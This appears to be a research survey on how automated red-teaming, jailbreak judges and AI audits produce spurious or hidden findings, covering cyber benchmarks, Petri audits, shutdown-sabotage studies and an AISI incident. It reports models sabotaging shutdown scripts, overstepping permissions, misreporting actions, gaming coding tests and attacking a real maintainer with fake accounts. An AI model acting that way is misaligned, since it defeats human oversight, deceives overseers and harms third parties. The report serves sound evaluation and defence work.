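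To check GPT-4o, three of the paper's authors rated 132 replies from 30 conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the raters had a stake in the result, and replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. Kappa also combines all the ratings into one figure, so we can't tell from it what share of GPT-4o's 5s the raters would also have given a 5. The 81.5% depends on that share.

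A held-out judge can gradually lose its independence. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts to compare conversation lengths, numbers of branches and amounts of training data. If they chose their final settings that way, they optimised slightly against GPT-4o. Choosing among a handful of settings probably has a small effect compared with training on thousands of rewards. An attacker could also target the final judge on purpose. Gao warned in the 2026 audit of jailbreak judges that anyone can attack an open classifier directly, because its weights are public.

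### Tuning the judge along with the attack

The attackers described so far trained against a judge with fixed instructions. *Align to Misalign* presents AMIS, a method that also improves those instructions, which are written as a scoring template. An inner loop rewrites jailbreak prompts, guided by detailed scores from a language-model judge, while the template stays fixed. An outer loop then rewrites the template so that the scores agree better with whether the attacks succeeded. AMIS reached an attack success rate of 88% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

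This addresses a problem with hand-written templates, which may reward the wrong things. A template whose scores track actual success should guide the search better.

But the outer loop only fits the template to the success verdict. If that verdict matches human judgement 80% of the time, so will a template that reproduces it perfectly. The two loops could also reinforce an error. Suppose the inner loop finds a few empty replies that the verdict counts as successes. The outer loop will then favour templates that score such replies highly, and the next round of the inner loop will find more of them. Readers couldn't tell from an ASR of 100% whether this had happened.

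Human labels would help, but a judge's instruction template can overfit to those too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers tuned on 15 sets of examples until it gave exactly the same verdict as people 80% of the time. On all 54 sets, the same instructions agreed with people only 51.9% of the time. In the same project, a search over an AI agent's instructions found a change that had no real content but suited the judge's phrasing, and it raised the measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80%. Developers who tune a template on human labels therefore need a second set of labels, not used in tuning, to check it.

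## Faulty test environments, 2024 to 2026

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and traps. In one test for game-playing AI, the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels below the entrance. An agent normally has to fight, plan routes and stay alive for a long time to get there, and earlier methods had often failed.

In 2024, Martin Klissarov and colleagues reported an agent that passed the test 40% of the time. According to Dharna and colleagues, when the team looked at how it played, they saw that it spent all its time on the first level, where it hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This makes a NetHack character hallucinate, so every monster randomly changes appearance, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The success check looked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent,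 so it recorded a win. The game and the check both worked as written, but nobody had considered how they would interact.

Other algorithms had taken the same test without finding this trick. The team suspected that its agent explored more deeply because its measure of progress came from a language model. So a lack of exploits in past runs is weak evidence that an environment is sound. Even if the algorithms tried so far almost never use an exploit, a stronger algorithm could still use one in 40% of its games.

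Whether an agent finds a flaw can depend on its pretraining as well as its strength. Dharna and colleagues also describe an OpenAI project that rewarded agents for obtaining items in Minecraft. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory early enough, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward counted these phantom items. An agent pretrained on a wide range of human play learned to collect them and got stuck, because a phantom crafting table can't be used to make a pickaxe. Another agent, pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, didn't have this problem, probably because it already knew the basic steps of crafting well. A team that had used only this second agent might not have noticed the flaw in the reward.

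### Crashes from the wrong bug

Developers also test how well AI agents can attack software. Here the agent being tested does the searching, and a faulty environment can make it appear to have a skill it doesn't have. In a typical test, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The simplest judge checks whether the program crashes.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 such tasks, built from real flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run the JavaScript code on web pages in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of crash to cause, and it has 90 minutes.

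Programs of this size contain many bugs, so a crash may come from a bug other than the one the task targets. On V8, GPT-5.5 caused a crash in 58 of the 103 tasks, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 42 tasks, 23 of them from the intended flaw. In one of GPT-5.5's false successes, the task called for memory corruption, but V8 shut itself down after reaching code that should never run.

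An obvious check is to run the same input on the program after its developers have repaired the flaw. If the input crashes only the flawed version, and the repair is the only difference between the two versions, the crash depended on the flaw. Several popular benchmarks use a stricter rule, which requires a crash before the repair and a clean exit after it. The table compares both rules with the results that Lee and colleagues confirmed by hand.

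| Agent's model, on 103 V8 tasks | Any crash counts | Strict before-and-after rule | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 |

If any crash counts, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 tie. Under the strict rule, all three models look about equally good, although GPT-5.5 really solved more than twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. (The time limit also affected this ranking, since Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the tasks.)

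A made-up example shows how the strict rule can fail. Suppose an old photo program crashes when a file name is too long, and a second bug makes it crash on certain pictures. An agent writes a file with a very long name and one of these pictures. The old version crashes on the name. The repaired version handles the name but then crashes on the picture, so the strict rule rejects a correct answer. Now suppose the name is a little shorter, so the old version handles it and then crashes on the picture. If the repaired version refuses all long names, it exits cleanly without opening the picture, and the strict rule accepts a wrong answer.

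Across all the agents and programs, the strict rule rejected 204 of the 464 real successes. It rejected some because the repair had left a related bug that the input still reached. It rejected others because the repaired program stopped harmlessly but with an error code, or because the test machine failed partway through. The rule also credited Opus 4.6 with 17 successes on V8, 6 of which were false.

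Lee and colleagues therefore added a third version, the latest release with all later repairs. A simple rule that accepts a clean exit from either the repaired or the latest version still produced 61 false successes, because later repairs can also remove unrelated bugs. Giving the crash reports from all three versions to a language-model judge worked best. The judge checked whether the crash had happened in the right file and was of the right type. It accepted 455 results, of which 451 were real, and missed 13.

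This judge did far better than the jailbreak judges did on contested replies, probably because the evidence is so specific. It made no errors on the two browser engines, where crash reports usually give the exact file and line. The true labels came from the same team, who reviewed the judge's verdicts and may have leaned towards agreeing with them, though a person can check a line number against a crash report fairly objectively.

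### Shortcuts in the test set-up

Comparing results with the repaired version can't reveal every fault in a test. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, some agents used their internet access to look up the answers. One opened the exact repair withheld from it, and another downloaded the original crashing input. Inputs obtained this way would pass any comparison between versions because they do trigger the right flaw. The team found the problem by reading what the agents had done, and reran those Linux tests offline.

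The early Linux tests also ran every input with full administrator rights. An ordinary user can trigger 98 of the 137 Linux flaws, and for these an attack that needs administrator rights is much less serious, because an attacker who already has those rights has little to gain. Lee and colleagues reran GPT-5.5's 73 successes on these 98 flaws with ordinary rights, and 49 no longer worked. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by limiting what GPT-Red could edit.

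An artifact can hide an ability as well as create the false appearance of one. GPT-5.5 seemed able to solve only 24 of the 98 in the early tests, but it solved 78 in new runs that enforced ordinary rights. It had taken the easier route in the early tests because the environment left it open, so those tests gave little information about whether it could manage the harder one.

A wrong answer in this benchmark can still reveal an unknown flaw. If an input crashes the latest version, it can't simply be using the old flaw, which has been repaired. Some of these crashes led the team to two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google. In this report's terms, those inputs were spurious as evidence about the assigned task, even though they exposed real flaws.

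### The Zero Energy router

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test of this kind, with strong defences and no planted way in. The models started on an attacker's computer with no account on the company's systems, and had to take control of the Windows machines in its research department.

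GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

However, AISI had misconfigured the network's router. According to the technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the company. It could then reach the protected internal services and the servers that manage the company's accounts without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, which would have been the first obstacle in a real attack.

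AISI still counts the runs as evidence that the models can compromise a well-defended network without human help. The router let the models reach the internal services, but they still had to break in, and did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs used the same faulty router, its failures also suggest that the shortcut wasn't enough by itself.

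So the result seems to be a sound measure of what the models can do once they reach the internal services, but it doesn't show whether they could have got past the outer computers. To find out, AISI could correct the router, change nothing else and run the test again, much as Lee and colleagues compared two versions of the same program. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so another 12 runs might cost about $2,000, or more if the corrected network took longer to break into.

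The network would still differ from a real company's in other ways. It had automated protection software but no security staff to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well with the virtual machines. Zorz lists these among the report's caveats, along with the lack of real users and of the cloud services most organisations now rely on.

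### When a model makes up the environment

Unlike tests of software attacks, which have a real program to run, audits of a model's behaviour often have no real environment. Petri is a widely used tool for these audits, and developers include its findings in their published reports on new models.

A tester gives Petri a short description of a situation to stage, called a seed. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and writes the result of every tool called by the target, the model being tested. If the target opens an inbox, for example, the auditor makes up the emails. After a certain number of turns, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several qualities, including how concerning the target's behaviour was. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point and try something else, so an audit can work as a search for bad behaviour.

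In such an audit, the auditor invents the target's entire environment. It may contradict itself or leave out a colleague whom anyone in that situation would ask for help. The target may also suspect that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism*, which proposed two remedies in September 2026, cites earlier work in which some models voiced this suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. In other work, models rated Petri transcripts as less realistic than real ones 95% of the time.

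The first remedy in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* is to use more computing power on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message. Another copy of the target model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks either the draft or the revision, whichever looks more like real use. Each draft goes through this process twice, and a knockout tournament then selects one of the four results.

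The team measured realism by showing a copy of the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit. The rate would be about 50% if the model couldn't tell the two apart. The method raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified more than nine in ten audits when asked directly.

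These figures have a familiar problem, since the model that rated the results had also helped choose the messages. This matters less than it would with a jailbreak judge, because the aim is to convince the target, and a copy of the target is the natural judge of that. Targets also voiced suspicion of being tested less often, as scored by two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second remedy is to run the target inside software that developers really use, such as Claude Code. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the four other models reached only 2% or 3%. Combining the two remedies worked better than using either alone.

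### What changed when the audits became more realistic

More realistic audits also produced different findings. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. These scenes typically combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody else to turn to. This combination never occurred in the realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels.

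Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, behaved worse in the realistic audits. The ordinary audits tended to make the harmful request openly, and the model refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was a small part of routine work for a plausible employer, and the model often went along, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it hadn't done in the realistic audits, and skipped approval steps. The ordinary audits may therefore have overstated GPT-5.5's readiness to take drastic action and understated the problems with the two Claude models.

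The realistic audits also drifted further from their seeds, so some of the change in behaviour came from testing something else. The drift was worst for GPT-5.5, where only 9% of the criticisms took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour still fell in audits that stayed close to their seeds. Even so, a real company could occasionally have fraud, a blunt manager and nobody else to ask. The ordinary audits show what GPT-5.5 might do in that situation, but not how often it would face it.

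The team also tried using the extra computing power for a longer search. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over many branches, and kept the most concerning branch. This found more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but the transcripts were far less realistic. Searching for the worst behaviour apparently tends to turn up scenes that look staged, just as searches in driving simulators tended to turn up crashes that depended on exact timing. The team thinks the longer search is still better for finding as much bad behaviour as possible in current models, which they say rarely seem to game their tests.

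### Starting from a real conversation

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from public records of people working with coding agents, which left the auditor less to invent. A language model picked a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor continued from there for up to three exchanges, playing the user and writing the tool results. The judge read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut.

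The researchers tested three models on 100 sessions with three kinds of situation, for a total of 900 audits. In one situation, the target has to upload its work but its password fails, and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the target needs to change a file that somebody has locked. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the test is whether the target changes anything anyway.

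A sample of 90 audits based on real sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42 against a set of other real sessions. The sessions they were based on scored 0.43 against the same set. Audits that Petri built from scratch in the same three situations scored 0.29. These figures aren't comparable with the 26% for Sonnet 4.6 above, because the judge and the real transcripts were different. Comparing scores within the experiment is more useful, although the 90 audits came from only ten sessions.

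The score may also be too high, since part of every transcript is real. Differences between the original sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in realism, so the judge may have been responding mostly to the real part. Comparing only the new turns with the turns that really followed would be a harder test. The targets voiced suspicion in 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of 100 real sessions. One target noted that a made-up file identifier looked fake.

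Continuation audits can only test situations that could plausibly follow from an available transcript. For example, a tester can easily steer a coding session toward a locked file but would struggle to steer it toward nerve agents. The method still seems clearly better for testing everyday overstepping, and independent researchers can use it without access to a company's private records.

Making the test more realistic can't settle whether a target that unlocks the file is ignoring a restriction or reasonably assuming that the user wants the work done and won't mind. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped unlocking the file, while Kimi K3 still did so in some cases. Unclear permission may therefore explain most of the original finding for the first two models, but it is a much weaker explanation for Kimi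 K3.

### The dispute over shutdown instructions

A similar question caused a public disagreement in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, had models solve simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the script that carried it out. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

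Many people took the sabotage of shutdown by o3 and o4-mini as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suggested that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and nobody had told them which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a statement that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the sabotage disappeared.

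Palisade then tested more models and more versions of the instructions. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, published later in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. In some cases the rate reached 97%. The rate depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally carries more authority.

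So ambiguity probably explains much of the original result for o3, but not everything that Palisade found later. Even for o3, the clarified instruction doesn't quite prove that ambiguity was the cause, because it also gave the model a stronger order. A model disposed to avoid shutdown might obey the stronger order too.

A cleaner test would remove the conflict without adding an instruction. For example, the shutdown could come after the last problem. Any remaining sabotage would then need an explanation other than the model trying to finish its work.

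### Replaying an incident with different facts

AISI had a more serious problem with a test environment in July 2026. It had given models a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

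Mythos 5 had called its victims "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for one of the fictional people that hacking challenges often contain. If so, the finding would largely be an artifact of a confusing test, and clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, models periodically replace their full history with a summary. The team took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the challenge, and that the model was on the real internet. The statements were written as if the model had come across this earlier. The team then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model making up the tool results so that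 nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But even with 16 statements, it continued the attack in every sample the team observed. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

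These results are strong evidence against an honest mistake that better information would have corrected. They also avoid the weakness of the shutdown experiment, because the 16 statements gave only facts and the team added the order separately. The order worked much better than the facts, though with 25 samples the true attack rate under the order could be between about 3% and 31%.

The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional were often poor too. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They consider this motivated reasoning, probably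 aimed at finishing the task.

Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, but its size depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### The replays were simulations too

The tool results in the replays were fake, so a model that treated the maintainer as simulated was correct in this case. It might have continued the attack because it noticed something wrong with the replay. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments for that reason. In 89% of runs on a larger set of 100 simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

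The problem seems smaller for Mythos 5. In those challenges it made such statements in fewer than 10% of runs, and it more often described the internet services as real than as simulated. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the written reasoning may be incomplete, and the team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify it.

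Newer Anthropic models did much better, with Opus 5 at 1%, Mythos 5.1 at 0.3% and Opus 5.5 at zero. But they also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would stay within the limits set for them. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The team couldn't tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising this kind of test.

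A target that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. But if it thinks only that the people in the scenario are fictional, it may do things it would never do to real people, and the audit then overstates the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the target says it is in a simulation, partly because models sometimes say this in real use. The maintainer in July was a real person, which supports their recommendation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them on the open internet.

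## How to validate what an automated search reports

Jakobi wanted robot controllers to depend only on the parts of a simulator that modelled something real (the base set), and not on the rest (the implementation aspects). The same distinction applies to red-teaming, where findings should depend only on the parts of the test that a real attack would also involve. But nobody seems to have published a test of the whole approach on language models. Teams have tried some of the steps below, while others are proposals based on the robot results.

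### What to keep fixed and what to vary

In a red-teaming test, the threat model determines the base set. Chouldechova and colleagues build a threat model from the criteria for success, the goals attackers might have, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their knowledge and resources. For an email assistant, an attack might count as successful if the assistant forwards a password-reset message to a stranger, and the attacker might be able to send one email but not see the rest of the inbox. The test has to model all of this, along with what the real assistant can do with its tools.

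The test also needs many details that the threat model leaves open, and these are its implementation aspects.

| Part of the test | Base set: model it accurately | Implementation aspects: vary them |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The definition of harm | The wording of its instructions, and the model that applies them |
| Transcript | What the target wrote and did | Labels, layout, and where long replies get cut off |
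| Tools | What each tool does and who may use it | Tool names, their order, and the wording of their descriptions |
| Sandbox | The access a real attacker would have | File names, dates, and the number of unrelated emails |

What belongs in the base set depends on what the tester wants to know. A company testing its own assistant knows the tool names and the system prompt, so it should include both. A developer whose model will be used by thousands of other companies doesn't know what tool names and system prompts they will choose, so it should vary them.

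Varying the wording of the judge's instructions makes the judge's quirks harder to exploit, just as variation does for a simulator. Suppose a trick misleads the judge every time, but only under one of four wordings. If each trial uses a wording chosen at random, the trick's score falls from 100% to 25%, below that of a real attack that works half the time.

Varying the judge's wording works only if the search ranks attacks by their average score over several trials. The usual attack success rate (ASR) counts a request as solved after a single success. If one wording in four is flawed, a trick that exploits it has a $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials. A tester who varies the wording but keeps the best of ten scores has probably made the results less reliable, because each extra wording gives the search another chance to find a judge error.

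### Why a fixed panel of judges is not enough

An attacker can learn the weaknesses of a panel of judges that never changes, just as the light-seeking robot of 1995 learned to rely on noise whose level never changed. This matters because many teams would rather use a panel than vary a single judge. If three judges vote by majority, a trick that fools two of them succeeds every time. Drawing one of the three at random for each trial would cut the trick's average score to two thirds, as would averaging the three judges' scores. A trick that fools all three gets full marks under any of these schemes, so how much a panel helps depends heavily on how often its judges make the same error.

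In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

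A panel can use such disagreements to cancel out individual errors. On a summarisation task, answers picked by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for a panel of five reward models that shared an original seed, and 90% for a panel of five with different original seeds.

The members of each panel still shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against a panel whose members had different original seeds, about half of its answers turned into lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. Training a summariser against such a panel doubled the length of its summaries. All the members rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to reveal the problem. Judges from different companies should differ more than five copies of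 one design, although the frontier judges described earlier also shared many of their mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with a panel of language models as evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on school maths problems fell.

Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this for models trained against the average score of $n$ judges. If the judges are unbiased, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of judges roughly halves it. If they share a bias, the trained model instead approaches the model that is optimal for their biased average.

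A pool of judges benefits more from different kinds of evidence than from extra members. For the email assistant, a few lines of code could check whether the password-reset message left the inbox, and persuasive wording in the assistant's reply would not affect the result.

### Looking for the judge's errors on purpose

A tester can vary only the details they think of, and Jakobi also considered this the hardest part of the method. One way to find others is to run a search for the judge's errors before the real search.

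In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the "hacker", by rewarding it for getting high scores from a frozen reward model and for avoiding detection by an "auditor". The auditor was a small classifier that read the reward model's internal activations and estimated the probability $A$ that a reply was genuinely good. It trained on new exploits as the hacker found them.

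They then used the auditor in an ordinary training run, with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ sets how severe the penalty is. At $\gamma=2$, a reply with $A=0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A=0.2$ keeps 4%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Unwanted behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Panel of reward models | Reward model with auditor |
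|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when the user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |

The auditor did much better than the panel on both tasks, though the model still gamed the coding tests nearly five times as often as before training.

Beigi and colleagues report that the auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of replies, depending on the task and the kind of error, and that its average AUC was 0.82, meaning that it rated a genuine reply above an exploit 82% of the time. Those error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same replies, so the two results must come from different test sets, and the error rates may be too optimistic for harder cases. When the auditor was trained on coding exploits and tested on the other kinds, or the reverse, its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so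 an auditor apparently needs training on exploits similar to those it will be used to detect.

Nobody seems to have tried this on a jailbreak judge. The method would need access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and the experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But a tester could use the first half of the method with any judge, by rewarding an attacker for harmless replies that the judge flags. The exploits the attacker found would show which details to vary.

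*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial safety judge called Jev more directly. The researchers chose Jev's question and confidence threshold in advance, checked its verdicts on replies with human labels, trained models with it as the reward, and then had two people label 200 of the resulting replies. Because the training was meant to make models safer, the main concern was harmful replies that Jev confidently judged safe, the opposite of the error that inflates an attack success rate.

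The rate of such confident errors depended heavily on how the judge's score was turned into a reward. When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, these errors fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful requests in the main run on Llama, according to a second judge. When the reward was rounded to 0 or 1, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The benchmark ASR also fell in those two runs, so a tester who checked only the benchmark would have missed the increase in errors. A tester should therefore measure a judge's errors under the kind of search it will guide.

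### A rare success still counts

The analogy with robots does not hold for unreliable attacks. A controller that reaches the lamp once in 50 tries is useless, but a jailbreak with the same success rate is a real weakness, because an attacker who can make 150 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers should vary the test setup to find out whether a success was real, but they should not require the attack to work every time. An attack that fails on a second try because the target happened to write a different reply is still an attack, though its success rate is lower than it seemed. If an attack works only when a tool has a certain name, it is real for any system that uses that name, so the tester has to check whether such a system exists.

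The record for each finding should give the number of successes and the number of tries. An attack that fails in all 20 replays could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, so those failures don't justify deleting the finding. If the assistant forwarded the password-reset message in the original log, and the test gave the attacker no impossible powers, that one log is enough to show that the attack can work. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and their criticisms of the attack success rate mostly don't apply to it.

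Someone still has to read the log, because the success rate alone can't distinguish a rare but real weakness from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would flag about one in 50 replays of an attack that never works.

### Six checks, in order

The checks below are mostly ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The control run is an exception, since it needs about as many as the original search.

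| Check | What it tests | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with the threat model | Whether a real attacker could do this, and whether it would matter | In use, but with few published error rates |
| 2. Rescore with a held-out judge | Whether the success depends on the search judge | Tested on language models, with mixed results |
| 3. Replay in a varied environment | Whether the success depends on an arbitrary detail | Tested on robots and driving software, and only in part on language models |
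| 4. Run the search on a control target | How much the search reports when there is nothing to find | A proposal |
| 5. Have people read a random sample | What share of the findings are real | Tested on language models |
| 6. Reproduce on the deployed system | Whether the weakness exists in real use | Tested in a few cases |

Code can test whether an attack fits the threat model by checking which fields it changed, how long it is and whether it had access that an outsider would lack. Teams such as OpenAI already enforce limits like these during the search. Checking the final list again with rules the attacker never trained against is worthwhile, because the attacker may have learned to get past the first set.

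**Rescoring with a held-out judge** is easy if the tester has saved everything. Noumi and colleagues propose storing the prompt, the reply, the model versions and the settings before any scoring. In their procedure, the tester also rewords the second judge's instructions, which is a simple way to vary the judge's implementation, and marks the attempt as unscoreable if the verdict changes.

The held-out judge should also rescore the failures. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with business software, used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as attacker, target and judge. When GPT-5.4 rescored 178 stored attempts, it agreed with Haiku 92% of the time on whether there had been any harm. It confirmed 89 of the 92 attempts that Haiku had counted as harmful, but also found partial successes in 11 of the 86 that Haiku had counted as failures. Rescoring only the successes would have missed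 all 11. (GPT-5.4 may have been wrong about some of them, as nobody reports human labels for these cases.)

A held-out judge can be badly wrong too. Lee, Moon and colleagues' second judge flagged some replies that Jev had confidently passed, but human auditors considered only 13% of these harmful. Disagreements between judges are best used to choose which replies people should read.

**Replay in a varied environment.** The tester reruns each attack several times with new file names, dates, tool descriptions and unrelated content. For software attacks, it also helps to run the attack on a repaired version of the program, as in the tests of browser flaws described earlier. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against versions of GPT that it had not trained against. This shows whether a weakness is widespread, but if an attack fails on another version, the original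 finding may still be real, because the other version may not have the weakness.

### A control target that cannot comply

A control target serves the same purpose in an attack search as a placebo in a drug trial, where people can improve without the drug. The tester runs the same search, with the same judge and number of attempts, on a target that can't do the harmful thing, so every success on that target is spurious.

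For an agent, the tester can remove the secret from the sandbox and leave the target unchanged. If the agent then makes up a password and the judge records a leak, the judge is wrong. For jailbreaks meant to produce useful instructions, the tester could ask about a poison that doesn't exist. A program that always prints the same refusal would be easier to build, but it would be a poor control because it never produces the odd or long-winded replies that cause judging errors.

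*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in science generally, stresses that researchers must actually run the control. For example, guessing among 100 options should be right 1% of the time. If a control with no real knowledge is right 5% of the time, clues are leaking, and the test is only as hard as a choice among 20. A judge's published false-positive rate is like the 1%, and a search may find the judge's errors at a far higher rate.

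No published study seems to have run an attack search on a control of this kind. The closest evidence comes from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests the instructions given to AI graders with questions that have no correct answer. A grader given generic instructions to reward decisive answers and penalise hedging made no errors in 36 trials on answerable questions. Attacks exploited it on 64% of the hard impossible ones, a flaw that testing only on answerable questions would have missed.

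The answerable questions were included to check that better instructions didn't reward every refusal to answer. The red-teaming equivalent is a target with its safeguards removed, on which the search should succeed almost every time. *ImpossibleRubrics* also found that the model writing the attacks refused about a third of the time on one kind of task. Such refusals can make a control appear free of flaws, so testers should count only the trials in which the attack ran.

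Suppose a search succeeds on 60 of 100 requests against the real target and on 25 of 100 against the control. Let $\rho$ be the share of requests with a real success. The other requests should produce spurious successes at the control's rate, so

$$0.60=\rho+(1-\rho)\times 0.25,\qquad \rho=\frac{0.60-0.25}{1-0.25}\approx 0.47.$$

The implied real rate is about 47%. This depends on several assumptions.

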